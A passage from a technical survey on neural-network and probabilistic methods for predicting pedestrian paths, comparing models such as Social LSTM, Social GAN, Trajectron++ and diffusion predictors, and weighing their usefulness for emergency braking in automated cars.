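| Interacting Gaussian processes, 100,000 random samples | 17% | 62% | 2.3 s |
| Dynamic window approach, a common reactive planner | 24% | 48% | 0.1 s |
| SARL, a neural network trained in simulation | 17% | 1% | 1.3 s |

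The optimised planner was much better than the sampled one and almost as efficient as a person. Replacing the Gaussian processes with straight-line predictions made the results only slightly worse, so most of the advantage came from predicting everyone jointly and from the optimisation.

The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated robot, but they had already reacted to the person whom the researchers removed. Every test therefore contained at least one route the crowd had left open, which suits a planner that expects people to make way. Trautman and Patel stress that they had not yet run the method in the real world.

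The original interaction term is also simple. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, criticised it for being written by hand and for treating people's destinations as known. They instead trained Gaussian processes on the ETH recordings to predict a person's velocity from a grid of neighbour counts around them. Each cell has its own length scale, so training can reduce the influence of cells that do not matter. The method estimates the person's destination from their path so far, but it needs a list of possible destinations.

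### What transfers to roads

A car can use Gaussian process regression without modification. Fitting it to a few seconds of a pedestrian's positions takes little computation, and it predicts a path with an uncertainty that a planner can use to limit the probability of collision. The model can also include destinations, because a pedestrian near the road is usually heading either along the pavement or to the other side, but the regression does not determine which.

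Assuming that people will make way for a fast car is dangerous, as is ORCA's assumption that they will take an equal share in avoiding a collision. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 2 joules for a 50 kg robot moving at 0.3 m/s.

The interacting model also assigns more of the avoidance to whichever of the two has the more uncertain position. Suppose the car's sideways position is uncertain by 0.1 m because the car is keeping to its lane, and the pedestrian's by 0.46 m, as in the braking example. The model then predicts that the pedestrian will provide about 95% of any extra distance between them, whether or not the pedestrian has seen the car.

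For a car 2 m wide that keeps to its lane, a closeness term with h = 0.5 m and α = 0.99 lowers the predicted probability that the pedestrian will be in its path from 80% to 63%. This drop comes only from the model's assumption that a collision is unlikely, so a system that brakes only when the probability exceeds a fixed threshold could brake too late.

Trautman recognised a similar danger and rejected a model in which everybody gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive. Trautman also argued that the joint model corrects itself, because as the robot approaches a person who does not move aside, the measurements outweigh the expectation that the person will. At 0.3 m/s there is time for this correction, but in the braking example the car's last chance to brake may come before it.

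A safer version would make the closeness term depend on whether the pedestrian has noticed the car, like the awareness variables in Roth and colleagues' path model. This version would have the same weakness at zebra crossings.

Freezing is also less harmful for a car. In the cafeteria, the independent planner was unsafe mainly because it tried to go around people and came too close to the walls. A car in its lane can usually stop and wait, which delays it but is normally safe, and the law may require it to stop at a crossing. The main benefit of modelling cooperation is therefore that the car can make progress through a steady stream of people.

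With the example's reaction time and braking, a car at 5 km/h stops within about 0.8 m. In a car park or on a shared street, it can therefore move forward slowly, observe whether people make room, and stop if they do not.

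## Neural networks that learn how pedestrians react to each other

Most of the interaction models described so far use a hand-written formula, such as one that makes pedestrians repel each other exponentially or share equally in avoiding a collision. A neural network instead contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets so that the network reproduces recorded paths. The network takes the recent positions of a pedestrian and of the people nearby, and predicts a future path or a probability distribution over future positions.

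### Training on recorded tracks

The training program cuts the recordings into samples of a few seconds. The beginning of each sample is the network's input, and the rest is what it should predict. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction is from the recorded path. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this with other samples.

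According to Zhang and Berger, networks that output positions commonly minimise the squared distance to the true position. This loss favours an average of the possible outcomes. If 60% of people in the braking example cross and the rest stop at the kerb, the best single prediction for 2.5 s ahead is 0.81 m beyond the kerb, which is 0.19 m short of the car's path. If the loss is the plain distance, the best prediction is the more likely position, which is inside the path. But if only 40% of people cross, the best prediction under the plain distance is the kerb, and the car receives no warning of the 40% risk that the person will cross.

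Raw coordinates are a poor input because they depend on where the map's origin lies. A network could learn that people turn at x = 12 m because one recording had a door there. Many programs therefore use displacements, the changes in position between time steps. An average walker moves 0.54 m every 0.4 s, whatever the location. The network predicts the next displacements, and the program adds them to the last known position. Errors accumulate, so if each of 12 displacements is 2 cm too long, the final position is off by 24 cm.

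### The ETH and UCY recordings

Researchers have tested most of these networks on the same five recordings of pedestrians, all filmed from above. The ETH set has two scenes, ETH and Hotel, with 750 pedestrians each. The UCY set has three recordings, usually called Univ, Zara1 and Zara2, with 786 pedestrians in total.

In the usual protocol, the network receives 8 positions, one every 0.4 s, which cover 3.2 s. It predicts the next 12, which cover 4.8 s. An average pedestrian walks 6.4 m in that time. Researchers train the network on four scenes and test it on the fifth, which measures how well it works in a place it was not trained on. They repeat this with each scene as the test scene.

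Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, reviewed 155 papers that used these recordings. They point out that the recordings contain little data by the standards of modern machine learning and few complex interactions. A more serious limitation for automated driving is that the recordings mostly show places without traffic, so a network trained on them learns little about how people react to cars.

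### Social LSTM, step by step

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which updates a memory at every time step. A separate LSTM for each person would ignore everybody else. Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, connected the networks of people who are near each other. Their predictor works as follows:

1. Every person has their own LSTM. All the LSTMs share the same weights, but each has its own hidden state, 128 numbers that summarise how that person has been moving.
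2. At each time step, the program places a grid of 32 by 32 cells around the person. It adds each neighbour's latest hidden state to the cell where that neighbour is standing, then sums blocks of 8 by 8 cells. This leaves 16 blocks of 128 numbers.
3. The LSTM updates the person's hidden state from the pooled grid and the person's own coordinates.
4. A final layer converts the hidden state into five numbers: the mean and standard deviation of the next position in each direction, and the correlation between the two directions. These define a two-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution.
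5. Once the observed positions run out, the program uses its own predictions as the next input, both for the person and in the neighbours' grids.

The grid gives every person an input of the same size, however many neighbours they have. It also partly preserves the neighbours' positions, which a simple sum over all of them would lose.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true position. If the spread σ is the same in both directions and the true position is a distance d from the predicted mean, the loss for one step is

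ln(2πσ²) + d²/(2σ²)

If the prediction is off by 0.3 m, the loss is 1.73 for a spread of 0.1 m, −0.26 for 0.2 m and 0.63 for 0.5 m. The loss is higher when the spread is too small or too large, so training pushes the spread towards the size of the typical error.

Alahi and colleagues compared Social LSTM with older methods and with two simpler versions. One had no connections between people, and the other recorded which cells were occupied but not the neighbours' hidden states. The table shows averages over the five scenes. Alahi and colleagues describe the average error as a mean squared error, so the values in the first two columns can be compared between rows of this table but not with later results.

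| Predictor | Average error | Average error where paths curve | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.97 m |
| Linear Trajectory Avoidance | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.74 m |
| Social force model | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.60 m |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, given the true destination | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.69 m |
| Separate LSTMs | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.98 m |
| LSTMs with occupied cells only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.64 m |
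| Social LSTM | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.61 m |

Alahi and colleagues report in their abstract an improvement of more than 42% over earlier methods, but in their results table the network's average error is 31% lower than the social force model's, and its final error is no lower. The network's clearest advantage is on curved paths. Most of the benefit of linking neighbouring pedestrians comes from knowing which nearby grid cells are occupied. Adding the neighbours' hidden states helps mainly in the crowded university scene, where it reduces the average error from 0.35 to 0.27.

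The network predicted behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one scene, it predicted that a person would stop to let another pass, and it predicted the paths of groups walking together better than a social force model with an explicit group term. It sometimes predicted that people would slow down earlier than they did. Alahi and colleagues still relied on the older model to choose settings such as the grid size, which they tested on crowds simulated with social forces.

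Researchers still build on Social LSTM. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) keeps its architecture but changes the loss function, because learned predictors often produce physically unrealistic paths in dense crowds.

### Graphs and attention

Pooling discards information. If two people share a block, the network receives only the sum of their hidden states, and anyone outside the grid has no effect. A graph network represents each person as a node and each relationship as an edge, and every node collects information from the nodes connected to it. An edge can carry data about the pair, and the survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists relative distance, speed and heading as typical examples.

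Early graph networks gave neighbours equal or fixed weights. Attention calculates the weights from the situation. The network computes a score sⱼ for each neighbour j and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If three neighbours have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first receives 79% of the weight and the other two share the rest. Someone approaching head-on can therefore influence the prediction more than someone closer who is walking away.

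Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, apply the same calculation to both time steps and people. They can process all positions at once, whereas an LSTM goes through them in order and tends to lose information from distant steps. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of items, so twice as many people require four times as many scores. *A Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods Based on Deep Learning Technology* (2025) notes that deciding which people a graph should connect remains difficult when interactions are complex.

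Attention weights show which neighbour influenced a prediction, but not what kind of influence it was. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) addresses this by having the network sort the relationship between each pair of pedestrians into one of a fixed number of types. The types have no predefined meaning, so researchers have to inspect examples of each to see whether it corresponds to a behaviour such as following or avoiding.

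Errors on the five scenes fell quickly between 2018 and 2022. Yue, Manocha and Wang (2022), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics*, list best-of-20 average errors of 0.58 m for Social GAN (2018), 0.19 m for the graph network Trajectron++ (2020) and 0.18 m for Y-Net (2021), which also uses a map of the scene.

The ranking is now of little use to a buyer or engineer. Finet and colleagues found in 2025 that many leading networks differ in accuracy by only a few centimetres and simple linear models remain competitive. Even the drone recordings from Aachen were accurate only to about 10 cm, so a car's sensor errors could easily reverse an advantage of 3 cm.

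### How maps and vehicles enter the input

A network can receive a map in two ways. The older method labels every pixel in an image of the scene, for example as "obstacle" or "walkable", and a network designed for images extracts the relevant features. The newer method lists the edges of lanes and crossings as short line segments with coordinates. This list is much smaller than an image, and it suits graph networks and transformers because they can treat each segment like another neighbour. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that any scene information requires extra network components and therefore more computing time. The open-source driving system Apollo still added a map-based pedestrian predictor in version 6.

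These networks usually represent vehicles as additional nodes labeled by type. Some also make the weight between a pedestrian and a vehicle depend on speed, so that a fast car can affect the prediction at a distance where another pedestrian would not.

To learn from such inputs, a network needs recordings made in traffic. Uhlemann and colleagues compared the most common sets:

| Recordings | Observation window | Prediction horizon | Positions per second |
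|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 2.5 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 |

Test vehicles recorded the last three datasets, which therefore contain the same problems a predictor in a car has to handle, such as hidden pedestrians and lost tracks.

### Snapshot, a small network for cars

Uhlemann and colleagues designed Snapshot to predict how pedestrians move in traffic. They used the Argoverse 2 dataset, which has over 250,000 scenes of 11 s each. The dataset's standard test requires 5 s of observation, which leaves only 1,572 pedestrian tracks for validation. They shortened the observation window to 1 s and moved a 7 s window through each scene in half-second steps, which gave them more than a million pedestrian samples.

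The input has two parts. The first is a table with eight rows, one for the pedestrian and one for each of the seven nearest other road users. Each row contains the road user's type and up to ten positions from the last second. The limit of seven comes from a psychological estimate of how many objects a person can keep in mind. The second part describes the 100 nearest map lines within 20 m, giving each line's type, the shape it belongs to, and its start and end points. All positions are relative to the pedestrian's current position and heading, so the network does not have to learn separately about people walking north and people walking east.

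One transformer processes the road users, and another uses attention to find the map lines relevant to them. A third component combines the results and outputs a single path of 30 points over 6 s, and the program interpolates between them. When Uhlemann and colleagues had the network predict all 60 points, it mainly learned the noise in the recordings. The complete network has 140,000 weights.

The table compares average errors over 6 s. Uhlemann and colleagues used only the most likely path from each of the other networks.

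| Predictor | Argoverse 2 validation set | New pedestrian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.719 m | 0.793 m |
| SIMPL | 0.686 m | 0.699 m |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.668 m | 0.698 m |
| QCNet | 0.654 m | 0.693 m |
| Snapshot, 0.2 s of history | 0.648 m | 0.617 m |
| Snapshot, 1 s of history | 0.605 m | 0.567 m |

Snapshot's abstract reports an 8.8% improvement over the previous best network. The detailed results show improvements of 7.5% on the original validation set, where the other networks received 5 s of history, and 18% on the new benchmark. The comparison somewhat favours Snapshot because it was trained to minimise the error of a single path, while the other networks can output several.

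Removing the map raised Snapshot's average error by 8.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for removing all other road users. Averages can understate the importance of other road users, though, because most pedestrians are not about to meet a car.

Choosing the seven nearest road users can leave out a relevant car when the pavement is busy. In the braking example, the car is 35 m away, so it would be missing from the input if seven people stood closer to the pedestrian. Choosing them by collision risk avoids this.

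When a person steps out from behind a parked van, the network has few past positions from which to predict their path. Uhlemann and colleagues first trained the network only on full one-second histories, and its average error rose to as much as 2.14 m when they gave it shorter ones. They then trained it in two stages, first on complete histories and then on randomly shortened ones. After this training, the error rose only from 0.567 m to 0.617 m when the history shrank from ten positions to two. Two positions give only one velocity, so the network cannot tell from them whether the pedestrian's movement is changing. In one recorded scene, it predicted a crossing from two positions, but detected from ten that the movement was changing.

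On a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, Snapshot took 3.5 ms for one pedestrian and 8.7 ms for 128. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 cm in 8.7 ms. The busiest scene in Argoverse 2 had 73 pedestrians, so even a much slower onboard computer might be fast enough.

Uhlemann and colleagues also installed Snapshot in an automated vehicle. At first, errors in the detected positions made its predictions inconsistent, so they added small random errors to the positions in training, which helped considerably. Snapshot still sometimes predicted that people would cross more cautiously than they did. They reported examples from the road test but no error figures.

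### Networks with built-in forces

Networks trained on recordings of ordinary scenes may fail in situations that the recordings do not contain, and engineers cannot easily find out why. Some researchers therefore keep the equations of a force model and let a network learn parts of them.

In the 1995 social force model, each person is surrounded by a potential that acts like a hill, pushing others down its slope, and that falls off exponentially. *Deep Social Force* (Kreiss, 2021) uses a neural network to learn the shape of this potential instead. Kreiss trained the network by running the simulation, comparing the simulated paths with the target paths, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. Engineers can still plot the learned potential.

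On simulated data, the network recovered the exponential shape from paths that an exponential force had produced, and a larger version with about 10,000 weights recovered a hill that was higher on one side. With this lopsided hill, everyone in a simulated corridor had moved to the right-hand side after 40 s, as people in much of Europe tend to do. A hill with a sharp tip at the front stopped people from blocking each other when they met head-on.

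On a real scene, the training did not converge, and it worked only when started from weights fitted to simulated data. The resulting force repelled people closer than about 1 m and attracted those further away, probably because many were walking with friends. Kreiss wrote that such methods "generally disappoint" on real data and suggested that a few seconds of positions may not contain enough information to predict a path.

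Yue and colleagues kept more of the original model and obtained much better results. Their Neural Social Physics keeps the pull towards the goal and the repulsion from people and obstacles, but the desired speed is no longer fixed. The desired velocity at each step is

(goal − position) / time remaining

so a person who is behind schedule speeds up.

| Model | Fixed by hand | Learned from recordings |
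|---|---|---|
| Kreiss | The equation of motion and the pull towards the goal | The shape of the repulsion between people |
| Yue and colleagues | The formulas of all three forces and the range of the repulsion | The goal, the relaxation time τ, the strength k for each pair, the strength of obstacles, and random deviations |

Their best-of-20 average error on the five scenes was 0.17 m, compared with 0.18 m for Y-Net. On drone recordings of a university campus, the error was 6.57 pixels with only the pull towards the goal and 6.52 pixels with all three forces. Almost all the accuracy came from the goal, which a separate network estimates, and little from the social forces. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025), goals are still hard to predict in unfamiliar places.

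Yue and colleagues tested denser crowds by placing 32 simulated people in the Zara2 scene, where the recording shows at most 14 at once, and 50 in a campus scene, where it shows at most 11. They measured the share of predicted paths that came so close that two people would overlap. In the campus scene, this happened in 0.6% of the paths from Neural Social Physics, 3.2% from Y-Net and 2.0% from another network. In Zara2, the rates were at most 0.2%, 2.2% and 3.2%.

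These results show that the built-in repulsion keeps simulated people apart at densities absent from the training data, but not that their paths are accurate. No recordings of those crowds existed for comparison, and people could avoid collisions just by standing still. The test also favoured Neural Social Physics because the other two networks needed 3.2 s of past movement, which Yue and colleagues generated with their own model.

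*Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025) nevertheless calls the model's ability to handle much higher densities "superb". It also lists successors from 2024 that keep the idea but change the physics. One uses a transformer to estimate each person's acceleration directly, and another describes the crowd by its energy.

*Optimal control for interacting particle systems driven by neural networks* (2021) compared learned forces with those of the social force model. When pedestrians met, the social force model slowed them down strongly, while the learned force acted almost at right angles to their movement, so they turned aside. This matches Steffen and Seyfried's criticism of summed forces. But the learned forces were harder to interpret, because the forces from people and from walls made sense only when added together. The social force model also scored slightly better on one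 measure.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Traffic and Pedestrian Models via Neural Networks* (2026) trains a neural network to model the forces between pairs of people, using short slices of recordings that each have a fixed number of people. In a simulation of eight pedestrians, the network kept paths more clearly separated than a social force model did, but this doesn't show how it would perform in a dense crowd.

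*Learning Extremely High Density Crowds as Active Matters* (2025) models very dense crowds as active matter, the physicists' term for large groups of particles that move under their own power. Yue and colleagues had expected high densities to require a different physical model.

### What a braking car can use

The observation window determines whether a learned predictor is useful in an emergency. In the example, the car has 16 m to spare when the pedestrian first appears. It travels 44 m during the 3.2 s of observation that the ETH and UCY protocol requires, 14 m during Snapshot's full 1 s window, and 3 m during the 0.2 s that Snapshot needs at minimum. A network that needs 3.2 s could not make any prediction before the collision.

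Networks also learn what people usually do. In ordinary traffic, most people notice an approaching car and wait, so a network may predict that a pedestrian will stop even when that pedestrian has not seen the car. In ORCA, an engineer can set the pedestrian's share of the avoidance to zero, but a network has no such setting. Removing the car from Snapshot's input would partly substitute for it, and the small loss of accuracy without other road users suggests that this would reduce average accuracy only slightly. However, the network would still have learned from the recordings that people often stop at kerbs.

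As with the switching models, these networks' predictions are safer to use for slowing down early than for emergency braking. A simpler rule for emergencies may be at least as accurate, because the constant-velocity model has been more accurate than some of these networks in tests.

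## Networks that produce several possible paths

A network trained to minimise the squared error of a single path predicts an average of the possible paths. If half of the pedestrians in the braking example cross and half stop at the kerb, the predicted position after 2.5 s is 0.68 m beyond the kerb, where neither group would be.

Adding uncertainty to this path does not solve the problem. The normal distribution that best fits both outcomes has a mean of 0.68 m and a standard deviation of 0.68 m. It gives a 32% probability that the pedestrian is in the car's path, but the true probability is 50%. A predictor has to represent the two futures separately, and researchers have found several ways to do this.

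### Adversarial training

*Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator summarises each person's past with an LSTM, combines it with information about everybody else in the scene, and adds a list of random numbers. A second LSTM turns the result into future positions, so different random numbers give different paths. The discriminator receives a complete path and estimates whether it was recorded or generated. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator better at producing paths that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

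Adversarial training does not reward the generator for averaging possible paths. Nobody in the recordings stops 0.68 m into the road, so the discriminator can easily recognise such a path as generated. But Gupta and colleagues found that the generator largely ignored the random numbers and produced nearly identical paths. This failure is called mode collapse. *A Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods Based on Deep Learning Technology* also lists unstable training as a weakness of GANs.

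Gupta and colleagues countered the collapse with a "variety loss", which applies the best-of-K error during training. The generator draws 20 paths for each sample, and only the one closest to the true path counts toward the loss, so training rewards varied paths. The table shows average results over the five ETH and UCY scenes for a horizon of 4.8 s.

| Predictor | Paths drawn in the test | ADE | FDE |
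|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LSTMs | 1 | 0.70 m | 1.52 m |
| Social LSTM | 1 | 0.72 m | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN without variety loss | 1 | 0.74 m | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN without variety loss | Best of 20 | 0.67 m | 1.41 m |
| Social GAN with variety loss | Best of 20 | 0.58 m | 1.18 m |

A single path predicted by Social GAN was no more accurate than one from a plain LSTM. Social GAN did better only when it was scored on the best of 20 predicted paths, which a car cannot identify in advance. Gupta and colleagues, who introduced Social GAN, also failed to reproduce the benefit that Alahi and colleagues had reported from linking neighbouring pedestrians in Social LSTM.

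The variety loss depends only on the best of the 20 paths, so the other 19 can be implausible without raising it. The loss also changes how often each kind of path appears. Social GAN attaches no probabilities to its paths, so a planner would have to estimate the chance that a pedestrian enters the road by counting the paths that do, and the loss distorts that count.

### A hidden variable with probabilities

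Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, gave the network a hidden variable z with 25 possible values, each representing a kind of behaviour. The predicted distribution is a weighted sum:

p(path | past) = Σ p(z | past) · p(path | past, z)

The prediction combines the probability of each behaviour with a distribution over paths for that behaviour. For pedestrians, the network predicts a normal distribution over velocity at each step, and the program adds up the velocities to obtain positions.

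Nobody labels the 25 behaviours. An additional network, used only during training, estimates which values of z fit the recorded future. Training raises the probability of the recorded path under those values and penalises any difference between this estimate and the one made from the past alone. If the penalty is too strong at the start, z may carry no information, so Salzmann and colleagues increase the penalty gradually. This kind of model is called a conditional variational autoencoder.

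In the braking example, suppose one value of z means crossing and another means stopping, each with a probability of 50%. After 2.5 s, the crossing position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and 88% of its distribution lies inside the car's path. The stopping position is close to the kerb and adds almost nothing, so the total probability that the pedestrian is in the car's path is 44%, compared with 32% from the single normal distribution. The planner can calculate this directly from the 25 behaviours, so it cannot miss a rare one by chance, as it could if it used randomly drawn paths.

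Trajectron++ can also output only the most likely path of the most likely behaviour. A braking system should not use this output, because it leaves out a less likely crossing, as a single-path network can.

The samples can still be implausible. A normal distribution around a reasonable path extends into places where nobody can walk. Salzmann and colleagues drew 2,000 paths in one ETH scene, and 4.6% of them ran through obstacles. Giving the network a map reduced this share to 1.0% overall, and from 21.5% to 4.9% for people close to an obstacle.

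The network can also take the car's planned path as an input, with the same benefit and danger as the vehicle force in a social force model.

### Choosing the end point first

People often decide where they are going before they decide how to get there. *It is not the Journey but the Destination* (Mangalam, Girase and colleagues, 2020) builds this order into a network called PECNet. The network combines a random vector with a person's past path to predict their position 4.8 s ahead. A second stage combines each person's past path and predicted end point with those of their neighbours, then fills in the 11 positions in between.

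Training minimises the sum of three terms: the squared error of the end point, the squared error of the rest of the path, and a penalty that keeps the hidden vectors close to a standard normal distribution. The penalty lets the program draw new vectors from that distribution during prediction, when the true end point is unknown.

Mangalam and colleagues tested PECNet on drone recordings of a university campus, the Stanford Drone Dataset, where errors are in pixels.

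| Paths drawn | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 pixels | 35.1 pixels |
| Best of 5 | 12.8 pixels | 26.0 pixels |
| Best of 20 | 10.0 pixels | 15.9 pixels |

PECNet's result for one path includes an adjustment that draws vectors only from near the centre of the distribution. Without it, the ADE was 22.9 pixels. For 20 paths, the program instead spreads the vectors more widely than in training, to cover more possibilities. The spread of the paths therefore depends partly on how many the test allows, and is a poor measure of how uncertain the person's movement is. PECNet also does not assign probabilities to its paths.

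When Mangalam and colleagues gave the network the true end point, its ADE was still 8.2 pixels, so most of the error lay in predicting how people reached that point. This matters for braking. In the example, a pedestrian who waits at the kerb until the car has passed and then crosses is about 2.6 m beyond the kerb after 4.8 s. Someone who walks straight out and then slows down on the road can be at the same point after the same time, but is in front of the car when it arrives. Predicted paths can therefore have varied end points without differing during the 1.37 s that decide the outcome.

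The survey *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes a related method that starts from a set of typical complete paths and adjusts each one to the situation. Such a set could include both waiting and walking out if its designers define them as separate types or if they emerge as separate types from the training data.

### Turning noise into a path

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it in small steps. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Trajectory Prediction via Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion*, applied this to pedestrians in a model called MID. Training takes a recorded path y₀ and adds noise to it:

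yₖ = √aₖ · y₀ + √(1 − aₖ) · ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and aₖ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. The network receives the noisy path, the step number k and a summary of the past, and learns to predict ε. To generate a path, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted noise at each of 100 steps, adding a little new noise each time.

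In the example, a crossing pedestrian is 1.35 m beyond the kerb after 2.5 s and a stopping one is at 0 m. When aₖ is 0.25, these positions become 0.68 m and 0 m, each with noise of 0.87 m, so the two futures overlap heavily. When aₖ is 0.99, they are 1.34 m and 0 m with noise of 0.1 m, so the futures are separate. As the program removes noise, each random start settles on one of the two. Gu and colleagues found that stopping the process early gives more varied but less accurate paths.

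MID's training loss compares predicted noise with actual noise and does not select the best of several paths. If the network has learned well, the share of generated paths that enter the road should therefore approximate the true probability that the pedestrian will do so. MID does not output probabilities, so a planner still has to draw many paths to estimate that share.

Drawing many paths is slow. MID needed 17.4 s to draw 512 paths in one scene, and Trajectron++ needed 0.44 s. *Intention-aware Denoising Diffusion Model for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) shows that some of MID's paths are twisted and that its predictions are already very uncertain in the first steps. This early uncertainty is a particular problem for emergency braking, which depends on the first one or two seconds.

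Leapfrog diffusion (LED, 2023) uses an additional network to predict a set of partly finished paths, so the diffusion model only has to run the last few steps. Its training again rewards the best path in the set, so how often a path is sampled is a less reliable indication of its probability. MoFlow (2025) trains a fast network to reproduce a slower network's output in a single step.

### Predicting everyone together

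A program that predicts each road user separately can combine incompatible futures. Suppose a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crossing, and each goes first half the time. Separate predictions give a 25% probability that both go at once, although this almost never happens. A joint prediction assigns probabilities to whole scenes, such as "the pedestrian crosses and the driver waits". *SceneMotion* (2024) compares models on Waymo recordings of interacting road users. All but one of the joint models outperformed a strong model that predicts road users separately.

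*Scene Transformer* (2021) reports its joint prediction results separately for pedestrians. The average error of its best prediction was 0.34 m over 3 s and 0.68 m over 5 s, compared with 0.41 m and 0.84 m for vehicles. Despite these smaller average errors, its predictions for pedestrians were outside the permitted error more often, in 38% of cases at 3 s compared with 29% for vehicles. One likely reason is that Waymo's test allows larger errors for faster road users.

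Some joint models generate motion in the way a language model generates text. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe such a model at Waymo. It receives 5 s of past movement, the road layout and the traffic lights, and predicts eight road users for 11 s:

1. The program divides possible movements into a fixed list of tokens, each representing a small displacement.
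2. At each half-second step, the network outputs a probability for every token, for each of the eight road users.
3. The program draws one token per road user and moves everyone accordingly.
4. The network receives all the tokens drawn so far and predicts the next step.

The eight draws within a step are independent, but each step depends on what every road user did in earlier steps. A pedestrian can therefore react half a second after the car starts to slow down. Training maximises the probability of the recorded tokens, so this method, like Trajectron++, learns probabilities directly. The probability of a complete path is the product of its token probabilities, but many slightly different paths lead into the road. To estimate their combined probability, the program samples 64 futures and groups them into 12 representative paths for each road user, each with a weight.

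This grouping can bring back the original problem. If the pedestrian in the example waits for the car and then crosses, their path is never more than about 1.8 m from that of someone who crosses immediately, which is a small difference over an 11 s horizon. If the program groups the two paths and averages them, the predicted position after 2.5 s is again between the kerb and the car's path.

### What more data and larger networks bring

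Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions of this network, with 0.9 to 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of driving by human drivers. They found that the loss L of the best network falls with the amount of training computation C as

L = a·Cᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computation does not remove. The most efficient use of ten times as much computation is a network 4.3 times as large with 2.8 times as many training examples. At the same computing budget, the best network is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

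The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are, but Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect other causes, including the limited dataset and the few details the network receives about each road user. These details are position, heading, speed and size, so even a larger network of this kind cannot learn from where a pedestrian is looking.

Distance errors and the pedestrian loss fell along with the overall loss. However, the published distance errors are averages over all road users, so they do not show how many metres more accurate the pedestrian predictions became. Most of the training data also shows ordinary driving, such as going straight, and rare dangerous crossings have little effect on the average.

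The researchers then adapted the networks to plan the car's own path and tested them in 30-second simulated drives. They counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Networks with more training failed less often. This is good evidence that learning to predict traffic helps a car drive, but the adapted networks produced only the car's plan, so the test does not measure their pedestrian predictions.

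Errors also fell as the number of paths drawn rose from 8 to 1,024, but with diminishing returns. Beyond a certain point, a larger network was a better use of the same computation.

### What a planner can use

A planner needs the dangerous path to be among the samples and to have a credible probability. Training can improve one at the expense of the other. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that a network trained only on the error of the best of its many samples learns a density approximately proportional to √p, where p is the true probability density. Adding samples to a region that already has many hardly reduces the error, while a few samples in an empty region reduce it a lot, so the network draws unlikely paths too often.

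The table applies this to the example, assuming the crossing and stopping positions are equally spread out. The middle columns give the chance that at least one path enters the road if the sampler reproduces the true probability.

| True probability of crossing | At least one crossing in 6 paths | In 20 paths | In 64 paths | Share of crossing paths after best-of-K training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
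| 1% | 6% | 18% | 47% | 9% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 96% | 19% |
| 20% | 74% | 99% | Almost 100% | 33% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 67% |

If a pedestrian has a 5% chance of crossing, an accurate sampler that draws 20 paths will produce no crossing more than a third of the time. Best-of-K training makes a crossing much more likely to appear, but it inflates the crossing probability almost fourfold. A car that used the share of sampled paths that cross as the probability would therefore often brake for people who were going to stop. For a pedestrian who will probably cross, the training lowers the probability instead, for example from 80% to 67%.

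Thiede and Brahma tested the square root numerically in a single dimension, like the distance from the kerb here. The distortion is probably weaker for complete paths, which have many dimensions, and for small K. They therefore suggest measuring it by raising the predicted density of positions at each moment to several different powers and keeping the power that gives recorded positions the highest probability. On recordings of pedestrians and of highway traffic, this correction improved the predicted probabilities.

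When a network predicts several paths and their probabilities, a planner can add up the probabilities of all the paths that put the pedestrian in front of the car when it arrives, even if each path is unlikely. Turning that sum into a safety guarantee takes further steps. The sum also averages over pedestrians who have seen the car and those who have not, because a predictor that receives only positions cannot tell them apart.

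## Reading a pedestrian's intention to cross from pose and gaze

A pedestrian about to step into the road and one about to stop at the kerb can have identical past positions, but camera images also show where they are looking, how they are standing and whether they are at a crossing. Crossing prediction uses these images to estimate the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road in front of the car, usually within the next one or two seconds, rather than to predict their future positions.

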